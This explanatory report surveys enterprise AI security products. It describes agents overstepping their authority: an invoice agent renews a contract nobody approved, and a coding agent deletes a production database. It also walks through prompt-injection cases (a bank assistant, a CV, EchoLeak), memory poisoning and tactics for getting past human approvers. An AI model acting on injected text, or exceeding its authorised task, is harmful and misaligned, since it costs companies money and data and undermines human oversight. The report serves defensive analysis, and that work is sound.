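# Enterprise AI security products: what they protect against and what they leave open

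## What changes when a company gives a language model access to its systems?

Companies buy enterprise AI security products to limit what can go wrong when their staff and software use language models. Some products scan the text going into and out of a model and block passages that look dangerous. Others list the AI systems running inside a company, restrict the accounts those systems use, or stop particular actions such as a payment or a file deletion. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and how much protection text-scanning products can still provide depends on how those connections work.

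### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. With a chatbot, a person types the prompt and reads the answer, and nothing further happens unless the person acts. An employee may paste a confidential contract into an outside service, act on a wrong answer, or ask for help with something dangerous. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal. Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran.

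An application built on a model puts ordinary software between the user and the model. The software adds the developer's instructions and data from company systems to the prompt, so text that neither the user nor the company wrote can reach the model. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a case from their security firm's testing of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes a crafted message in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asks the banking app's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records, the description becomes part of the prompt, and the model treats it as an instruction. The victim then gets a phishing message inside the bank's own app, where it is far more believable than an email from a stranger.

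This technique, called prompt injection, uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, for example to make a customer-service bot ignore its developer's rules. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as the transfer description, so the attacker needs no access to the model. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injection because one prompt can defeat both the model's trained refusals and the application's instructions.

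An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task by choosing and using tools over many steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, uses an agent that processes invoices as its example. Suppose a company gives such an agent three tools: one to read the accounts mailbox, one to look up vendor records and one to submit payments. Its task is to pay invoices the company has approved.

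A language model with access to a company's systems still only produces text. Software called the harness connects it to its instructions, its tools and the computer the tools run on. The harness first sends the model the task and a description of each tool. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to read a certain message. The harness carries out the request on the mail server and adds the result, called the tool output, to the prompt. The model then uses this longer prompt to produce its next call, perhaps to look up a vendor, and some rounds later it may call for a payment without anyone having to read anything in between.

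The harness, or the tool behind it, gets into the mail server or payment system by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software in. Many companies make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that saves them from writing a separate connector for every pairing of agent and system. Under MCP, the application that contains the model connects to a program called a server, which offers it data and functions from a mailbox or database. Because connecting systems this way is easy, the number of available tools has grown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions.

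The Bunq attack worked only if the customer believed the message. An attack on an invoice agent with a payment tool can succeed without deceiving a person, because the agent's output moves the money directly.

### Why a model takes data for instructions

The model behind the invoice agent receives all its input as one continuous run of text, including the company's instructions, the task, the vendor record and the email requesting payment. Developers tag each part to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train models to rank the parts by authority and to treat tool output as information, not as instructions.

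Older software can separate instructions from data more firmly. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the typed values to the database separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. If a recruiter's system puts its scoring instruction and a candidate's CV into the same prompt, a hidden line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate is just more text from which the model predicts the next token. Developers can use tags and training to mark the difference between instructions and data, but the underlying technology has no such distinction. He concludes that no product can remove the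 risk completely, and he tells buyers to beware of any that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides experimental evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags (developer, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then gave four models real user messages wrongly tagged as tool output. If the models had relied on the tags, the classifier should have reported tool output. Instead, it gave the user label an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. The models processed text that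 sounded like a user's as user text, even when it was tagged as something else.

A passage's position in the prompt also affects how the model represents its source, but position is a poor basis for a security boundary. The later a passage appeared, the less the model represented it as coming from the developer, and inserting the developer's tag made no difference. Confusion about the source of text also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the model represented the injected command least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it did so most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest current models represent their prompts the same way.

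Some newer models do resist attacks better in practice. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, many of them one or more generations old, on 40 long computing tasks with hostile instructions planted in files, file names and program output. Attacks succeeded in 3.2 per cent of runs against the most resistant model and 41.9 per cent against the least. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of its runs, so a company could not rely on refusals to warn it of an attack. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes the results of its own tests of current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time.

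A rate of 2.3 per cent might be low enough for a chatbot, but an accounts mailbox accepts mail from anyone, and mail costs almost nothing to send. If the rate carried over to real mailboxes, an attacker who sent fifteen messages to each of a hundred companies could expect to succeed at about two of them. The consequences would depend on what the agents at those companies can do.

### Permission and task authority

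A permission is what a credential technically allows its holder to do. Task authority is what someone asked and approved the agent to do, which is usually much less. The invoice agent needs to read vendor records, but the credential behind its lookup tool may also let it change them. Sundaram, who runs the security business of the internet company Akamai, describes an example in announcing a product for this problem. An invoice arrives with an instruction to update a vendor's bank details, the agent makes the update because its credential allows it, and the next payment goes to the wrong account. The result is the same whether an attacker wrote the instruction or somebody made a mistake.

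Akamai has a commercial reason to choose its example, because it sells the remedy. Narrowing the agent's permissions would solve the problem, at least in theory. OpenAI's example is harder because the agent needs every permission it uses and nobody attacks it. While processing invoices, the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The company already pays this vendor, and the amount is within the limit.

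According to OpenAI, an employee in this position recognises that a renewal is a new commitment and asks someone. Conventional payment software stops because its developers wrote no rule for renewals. The agent may pay for the renewal because it infers that this will help it finish the job. Although each component allowed the payment, it commits the company to a contract that nobody there authorised.

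OpenAI's employee is somewhat idealised, since real clerks also renew things without asking. But a clerk handles one renewal at a time and has a manager who may notice, while the agent works at the speed of software. The company wanted the agent because it can carry on sensibly when its instructions do not cover a case, and that same ability leads it astray. If a rule made it stop at everything unforeseen, it would work like conventional payment software.

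Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether to allow it. The renewal passes authentication and, in most systems, authorisation too, because the payment system compares the request with the credential's permissions and has no record of the task. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should therefore authorise every tool call separately, including reads, and check whose authority the call uses and for what task.

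### The confused deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is misled into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out computer time. The operators gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

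The user had no right to write to the billing file, and no component malfunctioned. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's request, and being unable to specify which one it was using for a given write. He proposed that the user's request include a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have named it as a destination.

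Like the compiler, the invoice agent has authority that the people sending it requests lack. It can make payments for the company, and it has permission to read a mailbox that strangers can write to. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because engineers could repair the compiler but can't make the same repair inside a model. He would rather put fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. One rule he finds attractive is that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, because an invoice is a request for money from an outsider. Someone has to decide which outsiders' requests the agent may act on, based on something other than the text of the request.

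### Reachable surface and blast radius

A company that cannot rule out its agent being mistaken or manipulated can still work out how bad the result would be. OpenAI uses two measures for this. The reachable surface is everything the agent could read or connect to, everything it could do there, and everywhere it could send data or money. For the invoice agent, that means every message in the accounts mailbox, the vendor records, the payment system and any account that system can pay. The blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with all enforced controls in place.

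Suppose the payment system holds any payment above €5,000 until a person approves it. The agent's reachable surface stays the same, but its blast radius shrinks because a forged invoice for €80,000 now needs approval. Sixteen forged invoices for €5,000 each would still go through without approval and lose the company the same amount, unless it also caps the daily total. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful with large sums would not lower that maximum, since the agent may not follow the instruction.

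Requiring approval for payments also does not limit what an agent can read. The guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it goes out, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. The invoice agent has no tool for sending mail, but if the payment system lets it fill in the reference line, it can put information there that the recipient will see. The company cannot undo that disclosure, even if it manages to recover the money.

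### The older tools underneath

Vendors of AI security products build largely on four kinds of tools that companies already had. Data loss prevention looks for confidential material, such as card numbers or customer lists, in outgoing email and uploads, and blocks it. Endpoint detection puts a sensor on each laptop and server that records what programs do and can stop any that behave like malware. Identity management maintains the company's accounts and controls which systems each one can access and what it can do there. Central log analysis collects logs from many systems and searches them for signs of an attack.

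Sundaram says that traditional tools suit people and applications, but not software that decides its own next step. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the example of the lapsed subscription supports him. When the agent renews it, the account is valid and has permission to pay, the company installed the program on the server, no confidential file leaves the company, and the log shows a payment of normal size to a known vendor.

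## Who sells AI security products, and what do they contain?

Start-ups built many of the first AI security products, including scanners for prompts and model files, and software that attacks a customer's own AI applications to find weaknesses. Larger security vendors then bought a number of these start-ups and combined the new tools with the firewalls, endpoint sensors and identity systems they already sold. Companies looking for AI security today therefore mostly find suites assembled through acquisitions, and where each vendor places its controls depends largely on what it sold before.

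### From start-ups to suites

The start-ups worked on two problems. One was employees typing confidential material into outside chatbots. SentinelOne, which bought Prompt Security, explains in *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* that the start-up used a browser extension and a small program on each employee's computer to record every prompt and answer. These tools could also black out confidential data, block a risky prompt, or show the employee advice on safer use.

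The other problem was attacks on applications that companies built themselves. Robust Intelligence automatically tested models for weaknesses and sold what Cisco calls the industry's first AI firewall, which scans a model's inputs and outputs. Lakera also sold a scanner, and collected attacks for it through Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a language model. Check Point (2025) says the collection contains more than 80 million attack patterns.

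The research firm Gartner divides the market in the same way, into "AI usage control" and "AI application protection". It advises companies to start with employees' use of outside services, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Winning the AI Race Starts with the Right Security Platform* (2025). Agents do not fit the division well. A developer may install a coding agent as casually as a chatbot, but the agent reads the company's source code and runs commands with the developer's access.

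Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 24 September 2024, according to its *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), and launched AI Defense, a product built around it, the following January. On 28 April 2025, Palo Alto Networks, best known for firewalls, announced its Prisma AIRS suite and a deal to buy Protect AI, which specializes in scanning models. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites a reported price of about $500 million. The purchase closed on 22 July (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

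On 16 September 2025, two more vendors announced acquisitions. Check Point, another firewall company, agreed to buy Lakera and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. CrowdStrike (2025), which sells endpoint detection, agreed to buy Pangea, a maker of prompt scanners, and reported the purchase as complete in its results for the quarter to 31 October. Its competitor SentinelOne had already agreed to buy Prompt Security. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* described a wave of such purchases. Akamai (2026), which runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites, completed its purchase of LayerX for about $205 million on 2 July 2026. LayerX controls what employees do with AI in their browsers.

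Palo Alto Networks meanwhile expanded well beyond scanning. Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of CyberArk, which controls access to powerful accounts, on 11 February. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Completes $25B Acquisition Of CyberArk For Identity Security Push* reported the price as $25 billion, about 25 times the combined reported prices of Protect AI, Lakera and LayerX. Most of that money paid for a large business that has little to do with agents, but the chief executive, Nikesh Arora, justified the deal by saying that the coming wave of agents would require the company to secure every human, machine and agent identity. Two smaller purchases followed. Palo Alto Networks (2026) closed its deal for Koi, which watches coding agents on employees' computers, on 14 April. Palo Alto Networks (2026) closed its deal for Portkey on 29 May. Portkey makes a gateway, a server through which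 a company routes the traffic between its agents, models and tools so that it can apply rules to that traffic.

The large vendors could offer start-ups a place in the customer's systems, which the start-ups lacked. A stand-alone scanner protects an application only if the developers send it the application's text. Cisco planned to insert Robust Intelligence's checks into the networking and security equipment that already carries its customers' traffic, so that developers would not have to do anything.

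SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security tripled in the year to its July 2026 quarter, according to CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. Prompt Security, which it bought, was among the fastest-growing parts. But when Cisco (2026) surveyed some of its major enterprise customers, 85 per cent were experimenting with agents and only 5 per cent had put them into production. If other companies are similar, some are buying protection for agents they are still testing.

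### Discovery and posture checks

Most suites start with an inventory. For the invoice agent, the inventory would record that the agent exists, who owns it and what it can access.

A product first has to find a company's agents, and vendors search different places. Akamai's planned product retrieves a list of hosted agents from agent platforms over a read-only connection, and scans the company's cloud servers for agents that developers built elsewhere. SentinelOne also searches employees' computers and records the employee behind each agent. Cisco keeps what it calls an AI bill of materials, a list of the software components in the company's AI systems, and a separate catalogue of MCP servers. These inventories miss any agent outside the places searched. If someone in finance connects a personal agent to the accounts mailbox through a browser, that agent won't appear in any platform's catalogue.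 Security teams call an agent that runs without their knowledge or approval a shadow agent.

A posture check compares an agent's permissions, connections and safeguards with the company's rules, without waiting for the agent to act. It would flag the invoice agent's lookup tool because the tool's credential can also change vendor records. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Enterprise* (2026), which introduced version 3.0 of the Prisma AIRS suite, the suite continuously assesses agents on 12 cloud and software platforms. Tool names can mislead. Sundaram gives the example of a tool called "record cleanup" that can delete customer data, and says Akamai's product will classify a tool by what it can do.

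Posture checks are good at catching permissions that an agent does not need. They would not have caught the renewal of the lapsed subscription, because renewing it required no excess permission.

### Scanning models and components

Companies usually download a model that someone else has published, or rent access to one, instead of training their own. A downloaded model is mostly a large file of numbers, but some common file formats can also carry program code that runs as soon as software loads the file. An attacker can therefore publish a useful model with malicious code inside it. A model scanner reads the file without loading it and checks it for code that a model shouldn't need, such as a command that opens a network connection.

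An agent has more components to inspect than a model file does. Besides its own code, it uses MCP servers and skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that it loads when a task needs them). Prisma AIRS 3.0 extends model scanning to all of these and checks them for unsafe permissions, hidden vulnerabilities and routes for indirect prompt injection. Cisco's open-source package DefenseClaw has similar tools and is meant to scan every skill, verify every MCP server and add each to the inventory automatically.

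The scan matters more for agents because their models read tool descriptions as well as data. If someone who writes an MCP server hides an instruction in a tool description, it reaches the model before the agent opens any email. Cisco calls this a poisoned tool. A component scanner can find the instruction before anyone connects the server.

A scan cannot show what an MCP server will return later. Whoever runs a remote server can change its descriptions after the scan, and a server that isn't malicious will still pass on deceptive content it receives. The attack on Bunq's assistant, for example, involved no malicious component.

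### Attack testing

In attack testing, or red teaming, a company attacks its own application to see what goes wrong. The vendors sell software that automates much of this. The customer registers the application, and the software sends it an attack, reads the response, and judges whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the software can reword the attack or continue the conversation, since an application that refuses a direct request may comply after ten harmless-looking ones. The customer receives a list of the attacks that worked.

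In February, Cisco (2026) added adaptive tests of this kind to AI Defense, covering single messages and whole conversations in several languages. A self-service version called Explorer Edition followed in March. Developers can connect it to their build system and repeat the tests whenever they change the application. Check Point sells a testing product that came from Lakera, and Palo Alto Networks says that Prisma AIRS 3.0 uses several agents together to imitate an attacker.

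Testers are also starting to use stronger AI models to attack the systems they test. Cisco is adding Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, to plan tests and devise attacks for each system (Chang and Varakantam, 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*). A tool that invents attacks on company agents would be just as useful to a criminal, so Cisco (2026) has restricted its use. Customers can test only systems that they own and have registered. Each test requires a named person to log in, and customers get no open prompt for giving the model other work.

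A successful test attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but a report of no successful attacks is much weaker evidence of security, because the next attacker may be more inventive than the tester. The report also covers only the agent as it was when tested, and a new model, tool or permission can change the result.

A tester that reads only the invoice agent's written answers could pass an agent that replies politely but still pays the forged invoice. Cisco similarly says that traditional scanning tools cannot reproduce the long conversations and access to tools that real agents have. To learn what its invoice agent would do, a company needs to give it working tools connected to a copy of the payment system, then check whether the agent made a payment.

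### Controls on a running agent

The remaining parts run while the agent is working. A prompt and output scanner checks incoming text for signs of prompt injection and outgoing text for leaked data or credentials. Check Point claims that Lakera's scanner detects more than 98 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5 per cent of harmless items. CrowdStrike claimed "up to 99%" for Pangea's scanner, based on internal tests. Neither announcement describes the attacks used in the tests, so a buyer cannot tell how hard they were to detect.

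Agent identity products give each agent its own account, so that a company can see which agent did what and limit its access. With Cisco's product, Duo, the customer registers each agent and links it to an employee who is responsible for it. The agent then receives short-term permissions for specific tasks or resources.

Runtime action control determines whether each tool call goes ahead. Prompt Security's gateway, for example, sits between a company's AI applications and more than 13,000 known MCP servers. It gives each server a risk score and can allow a call, block it, or remove part of its content.

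Some products only monitor activity. Akamai's works "out of band" by default, inspecting a copy of the agent's prompts, answers and tool calls while the originals continue uninterrupted. Companies will like this because they have nothing to install and a faulty product cannot interrupt their work. But an alert cannot stop a payment that has already gone through. To block anything, the customer has to send the agent's traffic through a gateway and connect Akamai's product to it.

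Logging records what an agent did so that someone can reconstruct it later. SentinelOne's newest product, described in Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*, joins an agent's separate events into one record. The record traces the user's request through the AI assistant and the MCP server that supplied the tool to the file or program that the tool touched. The product also flags differences between what someone asked an agent to do and what the agent did. Of all these parts, that comparison comes closest to checking task authority, but it depends on software correctly judging what the original request allowed.

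Palo Alto Networks argues that no single part is enough, because a tool that blocks bad inputs cannot govern identity and a model scanner cannot control behaviour. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a complete suite, but it also sells prompt scanners, so it is acknowledging the limits of one of its own products.

### Where each vendor puts its controls

Cisco and CrowdStrike disagree about where AI security belongs, and each puts it where its own products already are. Cisco, whose main business is network equipment, says checks in its equipment will let it see more of a customer's AI traffic than anyone else can. It also wants all of an agent's tool traffic to pass through an MCP gateway in Secure Access, its product for controlling connections to company systems. CrowdStrike, whose sensors run on laptops and servers, wrote that "AI doesn't live in the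 network" when it bought Pangea.

Both are partly right. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder on a developer's laptop. A gateway in front of the company's MCP servers has no record of the deletion because it happens on the laptop, but an endpoint sensor can detect it and perhaps stop it. The invoice agent may instead run on a software provider's platform, where the company can't install a sensor. In that case, a gateway is useful only if the provider lets the company route the agent's calls through it.

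The endpoint vendors have noticed this limit. SentinelOne's new product applies a company's rules about which agents may run and what they may reach, then checks whatever gets past the rules with the same behavioural detection it uses against malware. But the product also covers agents on platforms run by Salesforce, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't run on the customers' own computers. CrowdStrike (2026) has bought the browser security firm Seraphic and the identity firm SGNL, expanding into two more areas that a laptop sensor covers badly.

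Palo Alto Networks has tried to cover every part of the market by buying other companies. Its gateway comes from Portkey, its identity controls from CyberArk and its endpoint controls for agents from Koi. Its older firewall business is most visible in its work with the chipmaker NVIDIA, where Palo Alto's security software runs on a different processor in the server from the one that runs the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA want tighter control over AI agents* (2026), this design can enforce network rules independently of the agent's application. A hijacked agent would have a harder time switching the control off, but it could still misuse any connection that the rules allow.

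Check Point's more conventional plan is to add Lakera's scanner to the data loss prevention and cloud application protection it already sold. Akamai's older business lets it see public web traffic but gives it no presence inside agent platforms, which helps explain why its new product relies on read-only connections.

Microsoft has an advantage over all of these companies because many businesses already keep their employees' accounts and documents in its systems. Its identity product, Entra, includes Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts in the directory Microsoft already runs. Purview applies a company's data-protection rules to AI tools, and Defender looks for attacks. Agent 365 lists a company's agents in one register, where administrators can manage them.

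Amazon and Google build controls into the cloud platforms where customers create agents. Amazon Bedrock includes Guardrails, an adjustable filter for prompts and answers, and Amazon's AgentCore provides identities for agents and a gateway for their tools. Google Cloud has a comparable filter, Model Armor. A platform is a good place for such controls because it already runs the agent and often handles the tool calls, so the customer does not have to reroute traffic.

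Sundaram objects that a platform's controls cover only the platform's own agents, not those that employees bring or that developers build elsewhere. Every independent vendor uses this as its main sales argument. It is a fair argument for a large company with agents on four platforms and several hundred laptops, but much weaker for a small company whose only agents run on Bedrock. Sundaram still tells customers to keep the built-in guardrails switched on, and Palo Alto Networks says it aims to complement them. Cisco sells a toolkit that lets developers put Cisco's rules inside agents on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

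### What customers can use now

Vendors often present finished and planned features in the same announcement. When Palo Alto Networks introduced Prisma AIRS 3.0 in March 2026, it listed endpoint security for agents as part of the suite, but disclosed in a footnote that its purchase of Koi had not closed. Its work with NVIDIA also mixes the two. The security software on the separate processor is generally available, and so is OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation. Running Palo Alto's gateway on NVIDIA's Vera processors is still planned, as is a link between OpenShell and Idira, Palo Alto's identity platform, that would let agents avoid using people's permanent credentials.

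Cisco warned in February that some of the products it announced were still in development. In March it gave release dates for its log-analysis tools but not for agent identity or the MCP gateway. PCQuest's *AI agents face tougher security tests as Cisco taps Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Cisco will offer its testing with Claude Mythos to selected customers, with no date for a wider release.

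The table shows what the six security vendors that grew by acquisition had on sale or had announced as of 5 December 2026. "On sale" includes products that a vendor lists in its current range. "Announced" includes features that a vendor has presented without confirming that customers can use them, and some of these may since have been released.

| Vendor | Generally available or on sale | Preview or announced |
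|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Model scanning and attack testing for AI applications; AI gateway; runtime security on NVIDIA hardware; endpoint security for agents (Koi); identity (CyberArk) | Announced: discovery, posture checks, component scanning and attack testing for agents (March 2026); gateway on NVIDIA Vera; link between Idira and OpenShell |
| Cisco | Attack testing; prompt and output scanning (both in AI Defense) | Announced: component inventory, MCP catalogue and agent guardrails (February 2026); agent identity and MCP gateway (March 2026); testing with Claude Mythos (November 2026). Private preview: tracking of agents' costs (December 2026) |
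| CrowdStrike | Discovery of shadow AI, and detection and response for agents and prompts (Falcon AI Detection and Response); browser security (Seraphic) | None listed |
| SentinelOne | Discovery of AI tools; prompt and output scanning; prompt logs; MCP gateway (all from Prompt Security) | Announced: agent inventory, action control and joined-up logs (October 2026) |
| Check Point | Attack testing; prompt and output scanning (both from Lakera) | None listed |
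| Akamai | Discovery of employees' AI tools and control of the data they share (Workforce Protector, formerly LayerX) | Announced: discovery, posture checks, scanning and optional blocking for agents that companies build (on sale in the first quarter of 2027) |

The components that inspect text or test an application are mostly on sale already, while those that deal with an agent's account and actions are more often recent or unreleased. Two exceptions are Palo Alto Networks' gateway, which the company now advertises as generally available, and Prompt Security's older MCP gateway. For everything else, Palo Alto Networks gives useful advice in the small print of its press releases, where it tells customers to base purchases on features that are already generally available.

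## Which attackers and failures do the products assume?

Vendors design each product around particular kinds of harm, and one that handles some kinds well may do nothing about others. Security engineers record their assumptions about harm in a threat model, which states what a system should protect, who or what could harm it, what access each of them has, and which parts of the system are trusted. Checks belong at the boundary between the trusted parts and everything else.

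For the invoice agent, a company might want to protect its money from a stranger who can send email but has no account, and might trust its staff, its payment system and the agent's instructions. A scanner on incoming mail makes sense under that threat model, but it would not have caught the renewal of the lapsed subscription, because nobody sent a hostile email. OpenAI therefore recommends a threat model that connects the task someone authorised, the inputs that can influence the agent, and the agent's authority.

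### Five threat models in product documents

Products that control employees' use of chatbots are designed for well-meaning employees who paste secrets they are entitled to see into an outside service. The design treats the employee's intentions and computer as trustworthy but doesn't trust the outside service with the data, so the boundary is the browser window or upload form where text leaves the company. These products are much better at preventing carelessness than theft, because an employee who wants to steal a customer list can photograph the screen.

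A public customer-service bot faces an outsider who can type anything into it and read the answers. The company wants to protect the application's instructions and the data behind it. It trusts the developer's instructions and its own internal systems, so the trust boundary is the text box. Meiri writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026) that attackers increasingly work out an application's logic, tools and guardrails before they attack it. Meiri was writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall for such applications. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) supports the claim with a year of test attacks on deployed agents. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on such details, and the testers could often get them by asking the agent.

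Component scanners assume that someone has tampered with a model file, MCP server or agent skill before the company installs it. According to Microsoft, the skills marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, contained 336 malicious plugins, including programs that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. The scanners trust the company's own code and any component that has passed inspection. Because a component can change after inspection, OpenAI advises companies to block any newly added function, such as the ability to write data, until its owner has reviewed it.

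In the fourth threat model, an attacker hijacks an agent through content that it reads. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant leak data using the victim's own permissions. The company trusts the user, the developer's instructions and the tools, but not the content. The model therefore has to separate instructions from data within the same prompt, which Ye and colleagues found that models do not do reliably. The separation also has to hold over time, because Microsoft's testers often used a single successful injection to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, which the agent then carried into later sessions.

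Many companies also trust a person to approve risky actions. Microsoft's testers bypassed this control more consistently than any other. They wore approvers down with repeated requests or split a harmful plan into steps that each looked too minor to review.

In the fifth threat model, an approved agent exceeds its task without any attacker involved, as the invoice agent did when it renewed the subscription. The user, emails, tools and credential are all genuine, and the company can trust everything except the agent's judgement about how far its task extends. The boundary is between what the task authorises the agent to do and what its permissions allow.

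*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers both attacks on agents and accidental harm from agents' own actions. It treats criminals who use their own agents to attack companies as a separate subject. A single agent can face several of these threats at once. The invoice agent reads strangers' emails, depends on an MCP server that someone else may maintain, and can misjudge its task even when no one is attacking it.

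### The lists that vendors use

Vendors often describe a product's coverage by matching its features to public lists of AI risks. The best known come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community of security practitioners. The first five risks in its 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data and models, and careless handling of model output. The other five are excessive agency, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in the databases that models search, misinformation, and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

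OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Possible triggers include prompt injection, a harmless but badly written prompt, and a poor model. OWASP traces the vulnerability to a system having too many functions, too many permissions, or too much freedom to act without approval.

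Its main example is an assistant that summarises a person's email using a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, giving it a read-only credential, or making the user press "send" on each message. These measures don't depend on the system recognising the malicious email, so they would work just as well if the assistant forwarded the messages by mistake.

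OWASP replaced this list in August 2026. Its contributors compared practitioners' opinions with thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Excessive Agency rose to third place, while prompt injection stayed first despite a limited number of incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, said that expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency. The small number of prompt injection incidents is not very reassuring, since a company may never find out why its agent leaked a file.

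OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to examine agent security in more depth (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The table lists the ten entries with the examples Sotiropoulos gave in a presentation the following month (Sotiropoulos, 2026, *Agentic Security*).

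| Entry | Example | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | A hidden instruction in an email thread makes an assistant send old messages and attachments outside the company | Yes |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A crafted request makes an agent delete valid records as "old" and send the data out | Yes |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | A powerful credential leaks to a less trusted agent, and an attacker gets that agent to expose private code | Yes |
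| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Malicious data makes a tool suggest further actions, which the agent carries out | Yes |
| Unexpected Code Execution | A web page tells an agent to download and run a script | Yes |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text enters a model's long-term memory and affects its answers weeks later | Yes |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A fake agent joins a group and alters the instructions passing between the others | Yes |
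| Cascading Failures | A security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents shut systems down | Not necessarily |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | False information in an agent's memory makes it vouch for a fraudulent payment, which a clerk approves | Yes |
| Rogue Agents | A coding agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a production database | No |

MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It grew out of a similar catalogue that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations produced in 2020. Security teams can use it to describe how an attacker got in and what the attacker did next. It is much less useful for describing the subscription renewal, which involved no attacker. The security company Trend Micro has pointed out that accidental risks often come from a weakness that matches neither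 an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability.

Microsoft published its own taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, covering both safety and security. The June 2026 update added seven categories:

- compromised supply chains for tools and plugins
- instructions that quietly redirect an agent's goal
- agents that exaggerate their permissions to other agents
- deceptive images and hidden text aimed at agents that operate a computer screen
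- misleading material planted early in a long session
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of an agent's tools and internal rules

### Do the lists neglect failures without an attacker?

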